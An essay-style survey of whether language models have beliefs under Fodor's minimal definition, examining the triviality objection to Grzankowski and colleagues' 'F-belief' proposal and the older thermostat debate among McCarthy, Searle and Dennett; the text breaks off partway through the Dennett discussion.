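# Whether ascribing beliefs to language models under a minimal definition is trivial

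## What belief is and what a minimal definition of it asks for

Philosophers disagree about whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have beliefs. Some say they do, under a minimal definition of belief that requires only states with the right content and the right effects, and not consciousness or feeling. Critics answer that anyone can make a claim true by redefining its words, and that we learn nothing about the models from a claim made true in this way. To judge the dispute, a reader needs to know roughly how a language model works, what philosophers mean by belief, what the minimal definition requires, and what kind of definition it is.

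### Language models

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Given "The capital of Australia is", it assigns some probability to "Canberra", some to "Sydney" and almost none to "banana". Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes the steps in between. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and then revises the lists through many layers. At each layer, a token's list takes in information from the tokens before it, so the list for "is" can come to reflect that the sentence concerns Australia and capitals. The model computes its probabilities from the last token's list after the final layer. Software then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process to produce whole paragraphs.

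Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model a very large amount of text and adjust its weights, or internal settings, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well produce more quiz questions. In fine-tuning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train the base model further on chosen examples, or reward it for outputs that people prefer and for answers whose correctness they can verify, as in mathematics and programming. The difference matters for belief because pretraining rewards plausible continuations and, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth. For example, many people have written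 online that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and pretraining rewards the model for predicting that text too. Fine-tuning adds other rewards, including some for getting facts right.

A model is also only one part of the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and other software. If ChatGPT looks up the capital of Australia on the web before it replies, the reply is poor evidence of what the model had already learned.

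### Belief

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" without searching the web. Does the model believe that Canberra is the capital?

Philosophers use "belief" in a more neutral sense than ordinary English, where "I believe" often signals doubt or religious faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude people have, roughly, whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. Most beliefs are mundane, and people have hardly any of them in mind at a given moment. A schoolteacher in Perth believes that Canberra is Australia's capital even while asleep. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude because it is an attitude towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses and what it has in common with its translation into French. Hoping, fearing and doubting that Canberra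 is the capital are different attitudes to the same proposition.

Philosophers usually distinguish belief from hope or fear by its causes and effects. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) explain that evidence typically produces beliefs, beliefs serve as fixed points in reasoning, and beliefs together with desires produce action. Someone who wants to watch the Australian parliament and believes it sits in Canberra will buy a ticket to Canberra, not Sydney. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief because it has this causal role, whatever it is made of. So functionalism does not rule out a candidate merely because it runs on silicon. It also leaves open what kind of thing fills the role, and philosophers hold three main views on this.

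### Representationalism, dispositionalism and interpretationism

For a representationalist, to believe that Canberra is the capital is to have an internal state that has that content and plays the role of a belief, which requires it to be available for inference and planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view, though they disagree about the format of the internal states. Jerry Fodor took them to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". One of his reasons was that anyone who can think that Canberra is larger than Hobart can normally also think that Hobart is larger than Canberra, which suggests that thoughts are built from reusable parts. Others compare these internal states to maps.

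A representationalist would look for a state inside the model that carries the content that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and for signs that the model uses the same state when it answers the direct question, tells a tourist where to see parliament and corrects a user who has written "Sydney". If researchers altered the state, all these outputs ought to change together. If they found only a link between the phrase "capital of Australia" and the word "Canberra", with no influence on anything else, that would be a reason to deny that the model has the belief, however reliably it answered the question.

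Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true, and that internal arrangements matter only incidentally. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes their case with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what goes on in his head. A dispositionalist would give very little weight to one correct answer from the model and would want many more conversations, in which users reword the question or ask it in other languages, request a travel plan, give a quiz with "Sydney" as the tempting wrong option, or insist on the mistake.

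The standard difficulty for this view, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, is that what a believer does also depends on their other beliefs and desires. A person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas work and want to stay dry, so no set of behaviours follows from the belief alone. Robert Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes, accepts this and defines belief and desire together: to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. This is awkward to apply to a language model, because we have to say what, if anything, the model is aiming at before we can infer its beliefs from its outputs. A model aiming to please a stubborn user might write "Sydney" where a model aiming at accuracy would write "Canberra".

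A second difficulty is that people can keep their beliefs to themselves, like a Muscovite in 1937 who silently condemns Stalin's purges. In response, later dispositionalists such as Eric Schwitzgebel also count dispositions to have private reactions, such as feeling surprise.

Interpretationists return to observable behaviour and ask whether we can make sense of it by ascribing beliefs. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can use the laws of physics, use its design, or credit it with beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them. If the third method captures a pattern that would be hard to see by the other two, then for Dennett the system has beliefs, and there is nothing more to having them. Donald Davidson imagined an observer who must work out a stranger's language and beliefs at the same time, from scratch. On his view, a believer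 is a being whose language and beliefs such an observer could work out.

In the Canberra case, an interpretationist would ask whether we could predict the model's travel advice, corrections and quiz answers from the single assumption that it takes Canberra to be the capital. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies a test of this kind, checking whether one underlying belief would make a model's varied outputs predictable. Dennett and Davidson both accepted that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right.

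Proponents of the three views can agree about the ordinary case and still need different evidence. Suppose a user asks the model to play a tourist who thinks that Sydney is the capital, and the model writes "Sydney". A representationalist can say that the model still has its belief about Canberra if the internal state remains. A dispositionalist must write an exception for pretence into the relevant dispositions, much as for the Muscovite. An interpretationist will ask whether "believes it is Canberra, and is playing along" predicts the rest of the conversation better than "believes it is Sydney". Experiments on a model's internal states are therefore most relevant to representationalists, and experiments on its behaviour to the other two camps.

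### Fodor's conditions

The minimal definition at the centre of the dispute comes from page 10 of Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987). Fodor was defending everyday psychology, the practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, against philosophers who doubted that such states had any place in science. To fix what a defence would have to show, he set out what a scientific psychology must postulate if it is to count as endorsing beliefs and desires. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, reprint his three conditions on the states in question:

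1. "They are semantically evaluable."
2. "They have causal powers."
3. "The implicit generalizations of commonsense belief/desire psychology are largely true of them."

The first condition is that the state has content: something in the model must be true if Canberra is the capital and false if it is not. A computer's temperature fails this condition because it is not true or false of anything. The second condition is that the state affects the model's output, so a trace that a researcher could read off but that never affected any output would fail. The third is that the state combines with others as beliefs normally do. It should tend to produce the belief that parliament sits in Canberra when combined with the belief that parliament sits in the capital, and a plan to go there when combined with a desire to see parliament.

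The third condition matters most. Desires also have content and effects, so only the generalisations distinguish believing that Canberra is the capital from wishing that it were. Fodor did not say how much "largely" requires. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states with content and causal influence, and that reasoning with those states follows recognisable patterns. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief requires in some form.

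Fodor also presented the three conditions as part of a larger demand that a respectable science be able to acknowledge states of this kind. Someone who applies only the three conditions to a single machine asks for less than Fodor did.

### Demanding and undemanding accounts

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) offer Fodor's conditions as an example of a "metaphysically undemanding" account of belief. They contrast belief mainly with phenomenal consciousness, which means having subjective experience, such as feeling pain, joy or confusion. Many theorists think consciousness requires a highly integrated mind with emotional sensitivity and self-awareness, none of which is among Fodor's conditions. A person who learns that Australia's capital is Canberra may feel surprised that it isn't Sydney, and may be aware of now knowing better, but on an undemanding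 account neither the feeling nor the awareness is part of what makes the state a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues describe lower bounds, which are minimal conditions that a system could meet while lacking much of what accompanies belief in humans.

A definition of belief can be "undemanding" in this sense and still be hard to satisfy or require a particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rank theories by how much internal structure they require, and representationalism is the strictest, yet a representationalist can define belief without mentioning consciousness. Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism requires little internal structure but counts conscious experiences among the relevant dispositions, so a system with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer.

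Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that few theories of belief have required beliefs to be accompanied by conscious experience. They also argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. The example of the sleeping schoolteacher seems to support the same view. But a defender of the demanding view can reply that the teacher is still disposed to feel sure about Canberra when awake, and that people who readily credit aliens with beliefs may be assuming, without noticing, that the aliens feel things too. The examples therefore make the undemanding account reasonable without refuting the demanding one.

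### What a definition can be for

Someone who defines belief as being in a state that meets Fodor's conditions could be offering any of several kinds of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes three that matter here.

A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning that need not match earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given this definition, we can be certain that raimexes are rational without examining one. A descriptive definition is meant to capture what a word already means, so counterexamples count against it. If Fodor's conditions are a description of belief, a state that met them all but was plainly not a belief would show that the description is wrong.

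The remaining sort of definition is what Rudolf Carnap called an explication, which keeps the uses of a term that matter for some purpose and may change the rest. Mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. Nobody meant that by "pair" before, and the definition has some odd consequences, but it preserves the one fact mathematicians need, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match. We would likewise judge an explication of belief by its usefulness, for example in predicting what a model will do, and would not reject it just because it fit some everyday uses of the word poorly.

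Fodor both stipulated the conditions and made a claim about them that could be false. He introduced them with "I propose to stipulate", and then added that he was assuming them to be the essential properties of the attitudes.

A defender of a definition may also argue that it picks out a natural kind. A natural kind is a grouping whose members share many properties for a common reason, so people can expect what they learn about some members to hold for the others. Gold is an example. Every sample has the same atomic structure, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the next to have the same one. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts such kinds with things that are round and green, which have nothing else in common. Grzankowski and colleagues claim that Fodor's conditions mark out a real mental kind, which they name "F-belief". Their "modest inflationism"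 rests on this claim and holds that people may cautiously ascribe undemanding mental states to language models.

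## The triviality objection and the reply that minimal belief is a real kind

Modest inflationism starts from how people already talk about language models. Users discuss what ChatGPT thinks, and researchers ask which moral beliefs a model has. Grzankowski and colleagues treat this usage as evidence about what words such as "belief" mean, though science could overturn it. On their view, anyone whose theory implies that nearly everybody is wrong about language models must explain the mistake. Sometimes that is easy, as when a short conversation with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966, fools someone into thinking it has a mind.

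Most of Grzankowski and colleagues' paper deals with two broader arguments against attributing mental states to models. Some critics point out that models fail at a task when someone changes it slightly, and others say that a model's training or mechanics explain its outputs without any mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither argument decisive, and in their last main section they propose modest inflationism.

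The paper dates from June 2025, and Google Research lists it as under review at *Minds and Machines*. In the abstract on that listing, Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two versions of modest inflationism. The practical version recommends treating models as having minds where this is useful and the benefits outweigh risks such as emotional dependency. The metaphysical version concerns which mental states we can properly attribute to models. The triviality objection applies only to the metaphysical version, since talk about a chatbot's beliefs could be useful even if the chatbot had none. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but Grzankowski and colleagues raise the objection themselves.

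### Two readings of the view

Fodor's account of belief may be false. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes a rival account by the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who think that contrary evidence puts a believer in an unpleasant state, and that this is essential to belief. Shevlin, who is also one of the four authors of the 2025 paper, thinks language models are unlikely to meet such a requirement. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, a model could meet all of Fodor's conditions and still have no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore distinguish two things a modest inflationist might be claiming:

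- (a) The correct account of belief is undemanding, and language models meet its conditions.
- (b) There is a plausible undemanding account of belief, and if a model meets its conditions, people may legitimately say that it has beliefs, provided they make clear that they mean "belief" in this undemanding sense.

A defender of (a) has to show that an undemanding account such as Fodor's is right and its demanding rivals are wrong. A defender of (b) only has to show that Fodor's account is a serious contender, but must then explain why meeting the conditions of an account that may be false would entitle anyone to speak of beliefs. A doctor who diagnosed measles from a plausible but mistaken list of symptoms would not have shown that the patient had measles.

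Grzankowski and colleagues choose (b) and accept that they have to solve this problem. They give little argument for the choice, but reading (a) would commit them to one side of an unsettled dispute about the nature of belief, and they want both interpretationists and people who think mental states are natural kinds to be able to accept their view.

### The objection and the reply

The triviality objection comes from the proviso at the end of (b), that speakers make clear what they mean by "belief". It can take the form of a short argument:

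1. When modest inflationists say that a model has beliefs, they mean that it meets Fodor's conditions.
2. This model meets Fodor's conditions.
3. So when modest inflationists say that this model has beliefs, they speak truly.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion adds no information about the model beyond what is in line 2. A critic could agree that the model has states with content and effects, and that these states interact in the way Fodor describes, but deny that they are beliefs. The argument gives this critic no reason to reconsider. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that if they offered nothing more, they would have made the ascription legitimate by making their own view trivial.

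They answer that Fodor's conditions are not an arbitrary list. Human belief may involve more than the conditions mention, such as self-awareness or emotion, and in that case Fodor's account is incomplete as a theory of human belief. It could still have isolated a simpler type of state that is "in itself, genuinely mental". This is the state they call F-belief. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

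1. Fodor's conditions pick out a real kind of state, F-belief, whether or not human belief involves more.
2. F-belief is a genuinely mental kind.
3. This model has states that meet Fodor's conditions.
4. So this model has states of a genuinely mental kind.
5. If a model has states of a genuinely mental kind, and a plausible account of belief picks out that kind, people may legitimately call those states beliefs, perhaps with the prefix "F-".
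6. So people may legitimately say that this model has beliefs, or F-beliefs.

The authors offer the claim about models in line 3 as a working hypothesis. They don't state line 5 explicitly, but they need something like it, because a model could have a genuinely mental state that isn't a belief.

### Four meanings of "trivial"

Critics who call the ascription trivial could mean that it is true by definition, that it is true of almost everything, that it doesn't help to explain anything, or that it doesn't answer the original question. A definition can be open to one of these complaints but not the others.

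Anything that meets Fodor's conditions has F-belief by definition, but whether a particular model meets them is an empirical question, and answering it requires examining the model. Similarly, if a basketball club defines "tall" as over 190 centimetres, players over 190 centimetres are tall by definition, but the coach still has to measure the players to know which of them are tall.

Stipulating a meaning for "belief" does not settle which beliefs a model has, as an example in Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* shows. He uses "belief*" for a state that requires the behaviour of a believer but no conscious experience. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, rarely says anything that implies otherwise, draws the obvious conclusions where they matter, and doesn't change its answer without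 new evidence. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that the model probably had no belief* about the matter, although models at the time were very stable on common facts such as the capital of France.

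The critic can still object that reading (b) is true by definition. On this reading, if a model meets Fodor's conditions, people may say it has beliefs in Fodor's sense. No examination of a model could prove this conditional wrong, because its second half only restates the first. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the empirical claim that models have F-beliefs, but the claim that F-beliefs entitle us to talk about beliefs needs a separate defence.

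Whether a claim is true by definition has little to do with how many things it is true of. A term defined as "a prime number between 24 and 28" applies to nothing. All physical objects attract one another, yet this had to be discovered. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that a very undemanding account of belief may include too much. Their example is an account like Dennett's, on which simple chatbots and chess computers might count as believers. Shevlin responds that a chess computer's belief-like states are all about one game, while a language model's cover nearly everything people write about and can combine to produce new conclusions. He thinks humans and language models may therefore share a useful kind that excludes chess computers. How much counts as belief under Fodor's own conditions depends on how strictly we read them, and thermostats are the usual test case. Calling F-belief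 a natural kind doesn't settle how much it includes, since natural kinds can be as common as hydrogen, which makes up most of the ordinary matter in the universe.

Whether minimal belief is a real kind matters much more to the complaint that the ascription explains nothing. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko compares valves with predators. We define both by what they do, but the many types of valve have nothing substantial in common beyond the definition. Predators apparently share many properties besides hunting, so a biologist who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a predator can make further predictions about it. Ascribing F-belief to a model is informative if F-belief is like "predator", but if it is like "valve", the ascription adds nothing to what we had to establish first, that the model meets Fodor's conditions.

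*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar point about behaviourism, the theory that anything that acts conscious is conscious. If we can only infer consciousness from behaviour, the theory's predictions restate what we have already inferred, so no experiment could count against it. An ascription of belief would be empty in the same way if a researcher saw a model answer "Canberra", credited it with the belief on that basis alone, and used the belief only to explain that answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by checking the beliefs they infer against the model's responses to new prompts. They found that the inferred beliefs were useful for predicting the responses of highly capable models.

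Grzankowski and colleagues make the same complaint about opponents who say that a model's answers are "just next-token prediction" and need no further explanation. They object that this explains any answer equally well after the fact, so it doesn't help predict which answer the model will give. It seems fair to hold F-belief to the same standard.

The remaining complaint is that the ascription doesn't answer the original question. Suppose someone asks whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a philosopher replies that it F-believes this. Whether the reply is useful depends on what the person wanted to know. An engineer may want to know whether a travel assistant will use the fact when it books a flight to see parliament, and F-belief is relevant to that. A user who asks whether a companion app really believes they are a good person probably wants to know something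 else.

Some sceptics question the use of the word "belief", not claims about internal states. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" is shorthand for saying that it is not always appropriate to use "belief" for what a language model has. Shanahan could agree that a model meets Fodor's conditions and still advise against the word. Rathkopf (2026), in the lecture *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?*, gives one reason for such advice. He thinks some psychological descriptions of models can be literally true but misleading, because people carry over assumptions about agency, stability, reciprocity and accountability from the human case. For example, a patient who hears that a chatbot "believes" a drug is safe may assume that the chatbot would give the same answer tomorrow and would be held accountable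 for a mistake.

The prefix in "F-belief" helps readers avoid these assumptions only if people keep using it. Schwitzgebel expects that people will find it useful to talk about what robots and models believe*, get tired of pronouncing the asterisk, and eventually use "belief" to mean what he now means by "belief*".

Schwitzgebel also argues that a wider category can be what people were asking about all along. Imagine that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and that Jordan acts, reasons and feels just as Trina does but has a very different internal architecture. We could reserve "believes" for Trina and say that Jordan only "schmelieves" they are hideous. But then we would want a third word for what the two have in common, and it would be more useful than the other two words, especially for new acquaintances whose internal architecture we don't know. He concludes that this wider sense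 is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe".

The argument is a good reason not to rule out a model because of its architecture. It supports F-belief less than it might seem to, because Jordan has the same conscious experiences as Trina, while a model may have none. Schwitzgebel counts such experiences towards belief, which is why he needs the asterisk.

### Tuesdays and gold

An arbitrary definition helps to show what Grzankowski and colleagues get right. Suppose we say that something "T-believes" that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it has a state with that content that meets Fodor's conditions, or if a shop sold it on a Tuesday. A toaster sold on a Tuesday then T-believes that Canberra is the capital, and so does a schoolteacher in Perth who has such a state. The ascription to the toaster is not true by definition, since we might discover that the shop sold it on a Wednesday.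 But the toaster and the teacher have nothing in common that would let us learn about one by studying the other. Fodor's conditions, unlike these two alternatives, belong together because the third condition requires a state's effects to fit its content.

So F-belief is a better category than T-belief, but almost any category would be better than T-belief. Posłajko compares beliefs to heads of state. Many people really are heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to group them together. Yet they range from ceremonial presidents to near-dictators, and there seem to be no interesting generalisations about all of them. The category is neither arbitrary nor a natural kind. If F-belief is like this, Grzankowski and colleagues are right that their definition is not arbitrary, but wrong that it picks out a kind.

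To show that F-belief is a kind, they would need to find that F-beliefs share properties that are not already in the definition. It isn't enough that a model with the F-belief that Canberra is the capital also tends to conclude that parliament sits there, because Fodor's third condition already requires such inferences. A shared quirk would be better evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues describe one while making a different point. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often made the same mistake. Fodor's conditions give us no reason to expect this. But the models may have picked up the association from the human writing they were trained on, so the shared mistake is weak evidence that human and model beliefs work alike.

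Even if F-belief is a natural kind, that doesn't answer the triviality objection. If we defined "belief" as having atomic number 79, the word would pick out gold, which is a natural kind. A chemist could then prove a jeweller wrong for saying that a wedding ring "has beliefs". The claim would be false of most objects, and it would be informative, because it implies that the ring won't rust. But someone who wondered whether the ring had beliefs in the ordinary sense would learn nothing about that from the claim.

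The gold definition therefore avoids every complaint except that it doesn't answer the original question, and there it fails completely. Natural kinds let us predict and explain, but they don't guarantee that we have picked the kind we were asking about. (Whether a definition needs to pick out a natural kind at all in order to be worth having is a separate matter.)

Grzankowski and colleagues can correctly reply that gold is not a *mental* kind, but this doesn't quite solve the problem. Suppose we define "belief" as what everyone else calls desire. A model that wanted Canberra to be the capital would then "believe" that it was. That state might be real and mental, but it would still be a desire. F-belief must therefore also be related to ordinary belief closely enough to justify using the same word. Fodor's third condition helps again here because it separates beliefs from desires. Grzankowski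 and colleagues also describe F-belief as the "core" of something richer, which suggests that human belief is F-belief with additions.

### What would make F-belief mental

Grzankowski and colleagues mostly assert, rather than argue, that F-belief is genuinely mental. Shevlin observes that philosophers have traditionally recognised two marks of the mental, consciousness and intentionality (being about something). F-belief doesn't require consciousness, so if it has either mark, that mark must be intentionality.

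But many things that nobody considers mental are about something, such as road signs, which people have given a meaning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a harder case, the language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023. These programs use a language model to pursue goals, which they store along with their observations as English sentences in text files. The sentences have content, they directly affect what the agent does, and we can reason about its behaviour by treating them as its beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that the agents have beliefs in Fodor's sense.

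If they are right, a sentence in a text file can be an F-belief, and some people will take this as a reason to doubt that F-beliefs are always mental. A defender can answer that the file alone is no more a belief than a few brain cells would be, and that the mental state consists in the whole agent's use of the file. That answer is reasonable, but it means that belief depends on how a system uses content as well as on the content itself.

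It is also uncertain whether language models' states have content in the strict sense. Some philosophers think that a state is about Canberra only if it has the right causal connection to the city, or if evolution or a similar process gave it the function of representing the city. Shevlin sets these theories aside and talks about content only in the looser sense in which psychologists use it to explain and predict behaviour. He accepts that anyone who requires more will find his case for model mentality incomplete. This matters for the earlier argument, because content was supposed to make F-belief mental.

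A functionalist could also defend the claim by arguing that if a state is mental because of its causal role, and F-beliefs have the causal role of beliefs, then F-beliefs are mental. But a functionalist who thinks this role is all there is to belief has already accepted reading (a), on which an undemanding account of belief is correct, and has no need to introduce F-belief as something less demanding than belief.

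The most promising argument is probably that F-belief is a general kind of which human belief is one variety. Shevlin, who looks for a kind common to humans and language models, compares belief to vision. Light causes one electrical change in the light-sensitive cells of vertebrate eyes and the opposite change in those of many insects and molluscs. A biologist who studies only vertebrates would treat the vertebrate mechanism as essential to vision, while one who studies animals in general would define vision broadly enough to include both. Similarly, a psychologist who studies humans might include emotion in a theory of belief, while someone who studies intelligent systems in general might leave it out.

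Leaving something out doesn't always produce a simpler version of the same thing, though. If we take away the couple and the vows from a wedding, we are left with a party, which is real and part of most weddings but is not a minimal wedding. Nobody thought that the electrical details were what made something vision, but many people do think that consciousness is what makes a state mental. If they are right, a state without any connection to consciousness might be no more a minimal belief than the party is a minimal wedding. Grzankowski and colleagues would need to show that this view is wrong. They can't do so with their distinction between demanding and undemanding states, because it depends on the assumption that belief without consciousness is still mental.

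Grzankowski and colleagues also weaken their claim by saying that Fodor's conditions isolate a "mental kind or mental function". Posłajko's example of valves shows that things can share a function and very little else. If a mental function is enough, Grzankowski and colleagues don't have to show that F-beliefs share any properties beyond those in the definition, but they lose their answer to the complaint that the ascription explains nothing. The phrase is harmless if they mean a function like being a predator, since predators have more in common than their function. But then they have to show that F-belief is such a function, which is as hard as showing that it is a kind. Posłajko thinks that, on current evidence, believing a particular proposition is more like being a valve, though he allows that this could turn out to be wrong.

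### Whether the reply gives up the advantage of reading (b)

Reading (b) was attractive because its defenders didn't have to say which account of belief is true. In replying to the triviality objection, Grzankowski and colleagues do make a substantial claim, that Fodor's account picks out a genuine mental kind. But this commits them to less than (a) would, in that they don't have to claim Fodor's account is the correct account of belief. Even if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that human belief essentially involves emotion, F-belief could still exist as a simpler kind.

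In another respect, the reply commits its defenders to more, because it requires belief to be a natural kind. A person could accept Fodor's account of belief without thinking that belief is a natural kind, just as we can define "head of state" correctly without thinking that heads of state are one. A philosopher such as Posłajko, who thinks people often ascribe beliefs truly but doubts that belief is a natural kind, could therefore accept (a) but would have to reject the reply.

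The reply also makes the plausibility of Fodor's account matter very little. If his conditions pick out a mental kind, we can correctly ascribe F-belief to whatever meets them, even if everyone comes to reject the conditions as a theory of human belief. If they don't, their plausibility doesn't help, just as the plausibility of the mistaken list of symptoms didn't help the doctor. So the position Grzankowski and colleagues end up defending differs from (b) as they first stated it, because it depends on whether F-belief is real, mental and close enough to belief.

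Everyday usage, their starting point, might help them with the last of these. They compare "belief" with "plant". Botanists have revised the everyday concept somewhat, deciding that kelp is not a plant, but they still use it to decide which scientific group the word fits best. The group of all green plants fits better than either of its two main branches, because each branch leaves out too much of what people call plants. If people readily say that language models believe things, then the kind that best fits "belief" should include language models, provided there is such a kind. This would also explain what is wrong with the gold definition, since nobody says that wedding rings believe things.

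One worry is that the argument is circular, because if we choose a kind partly because it includes language models, we can't then claim to have discovered that they belong to it. The kelp example partly answers this, since it shows that scientists can include something in their initial sample and later exclude it. A bigger difficulty is that many people also think chatbots are conscious. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. When these people say that a chatbot believes something, they may not mean an undemanding state. If so, their usage is poor evidence that "belief" fits F-belief.

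In his 2026 paper, Shevlin moves away from the idea that belief is a single kind with a boundary. He still thinks humans and language models may share a scientific kind, but grants that the search for one might fail. He suggests that states can be more or less belief-like in several respects, such as how they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion comes with them. One of his examples is the Capgras delusion, in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative but don't work this into their wider picture of the world. A model's state about Canberra might similarly be very belief-like in how the model reasons with it but not at all belief-like emotionally.

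This is more informative than a yes or no, but it makes the reply to the triviality objection harder to defend. If belief-like states differ from other states only by degree, with no natural boundary, then the boundary set by Fodor's conditions is one we chose for our purposes, and we would have to defend it by its usefulness. The reply could still work if the states formed clusters, with human and model beliefs close together and the states of chess computers far away, because "F-belief" could then name a cluster.

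## Thermostats, dictionaries and lookup tables as test cases

A definition of belief isn't much use if it applies even to door handles. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block calls this fault "liberalism", which means ascribing mental properties to things that don't have them. The complaint that an easily met definition is true of almost everything is a charge of liberalism. Philosophers were arguing about this problem long before language models existed, mostly using household objects as examples.

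### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy considers a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise does nothing. He credits it with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. He adds that it doesn't understand the concept "too cold", since those are our words for what it believes.

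McCarthy grants that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he partly wanted to provoke people who thought all talk of machine belief was sloppy. But he also thinks that ascribing beliefs to a machine lets us express what we know about its state, which is often hard to express in any other way. Even someone who has the full text of a program usually can't observe what state it is in, and simulating it may take far too long. If a shared computer refuses to run a user's program, a technician who knows little about the system's internals can still test the hypothesis that the computer believes the user has used up his quota.

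McCarthy finds thermostats a useful case because they are so simple that we can see everything involved in ascribing beliefs to them. They also work by different mechanisms, and "believes the room is too cold" describes something they have in common. He used the idea himself when the upper floor of his house overheated, wondering whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold up there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Both were right about the temperature, and the cause was a stuck valve.

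McCarthy limits which beliefs can be ascribed to a machine by setting standards for a complete list of what it believes in each of its states, rather than defining belief one state at a time. A good list includes the obvious consequences of the beliefs on it, is mostly consistent, changes sensibly as information comes in, and makes the machine's behaviour look like a reasonable way to pursue its goals. If two lists explain the behaviour equally well and one includes everything on the other and more, McCarthy prefers the shorter one. The best list for a stone is empty because a stone doesn't do anything.

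### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quotes McCarthy's remark that thermostats can have beliefs as a warning against the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He thinks people who hold this view should be able to say what separates minds from everything else. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the same sense as our children, Searle argues, then the mind is everywhere, and the theory can't explain what is special about it. He also insists that whether something is mental must depend on the thing itself, because otherwise anyone could count hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental.

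Searle starts from the claim that thermostats have no beliefs, which he treats as a basic fact about the mind and openly declines to argue for. He concludes that any theory that denies it is false. He does list some features that he thinks real beliefs have and a thermostat's states lack. For example, beliefs have content, and they can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. A defender of a minimal definition can agree that beliefs have content but will say that nervousness accompanies human belief without being part of it.

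Searle also overstates McCarthy's view. McCarthy had written that most machines *capable of solving problems* seem to have beliefs, and Searle takes this to cover the telephone and the light switch. In a draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denies this and says that we should ascribe beliefs only where they are the best way to express what someone knows about a system. Thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to turn off. McCarthy compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only counted nothing or one thing, but a number system should still include 0 and 1.

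This deals with the telephone, but it leaves room for Searle's objection. The child finds it helpful to think of the thermostat as a believer and a heating engineer doesn't, so whether the thermostat has beliefs seems to depend on who is asking. Searle's complaint about hurricanes was about this dependence.

### How much freedom an interpreter has

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) agrees that it would be intolerable if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. His own theory counts as a believer anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires, and it might seem to include even more than McCarthy's. For example, we could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put.

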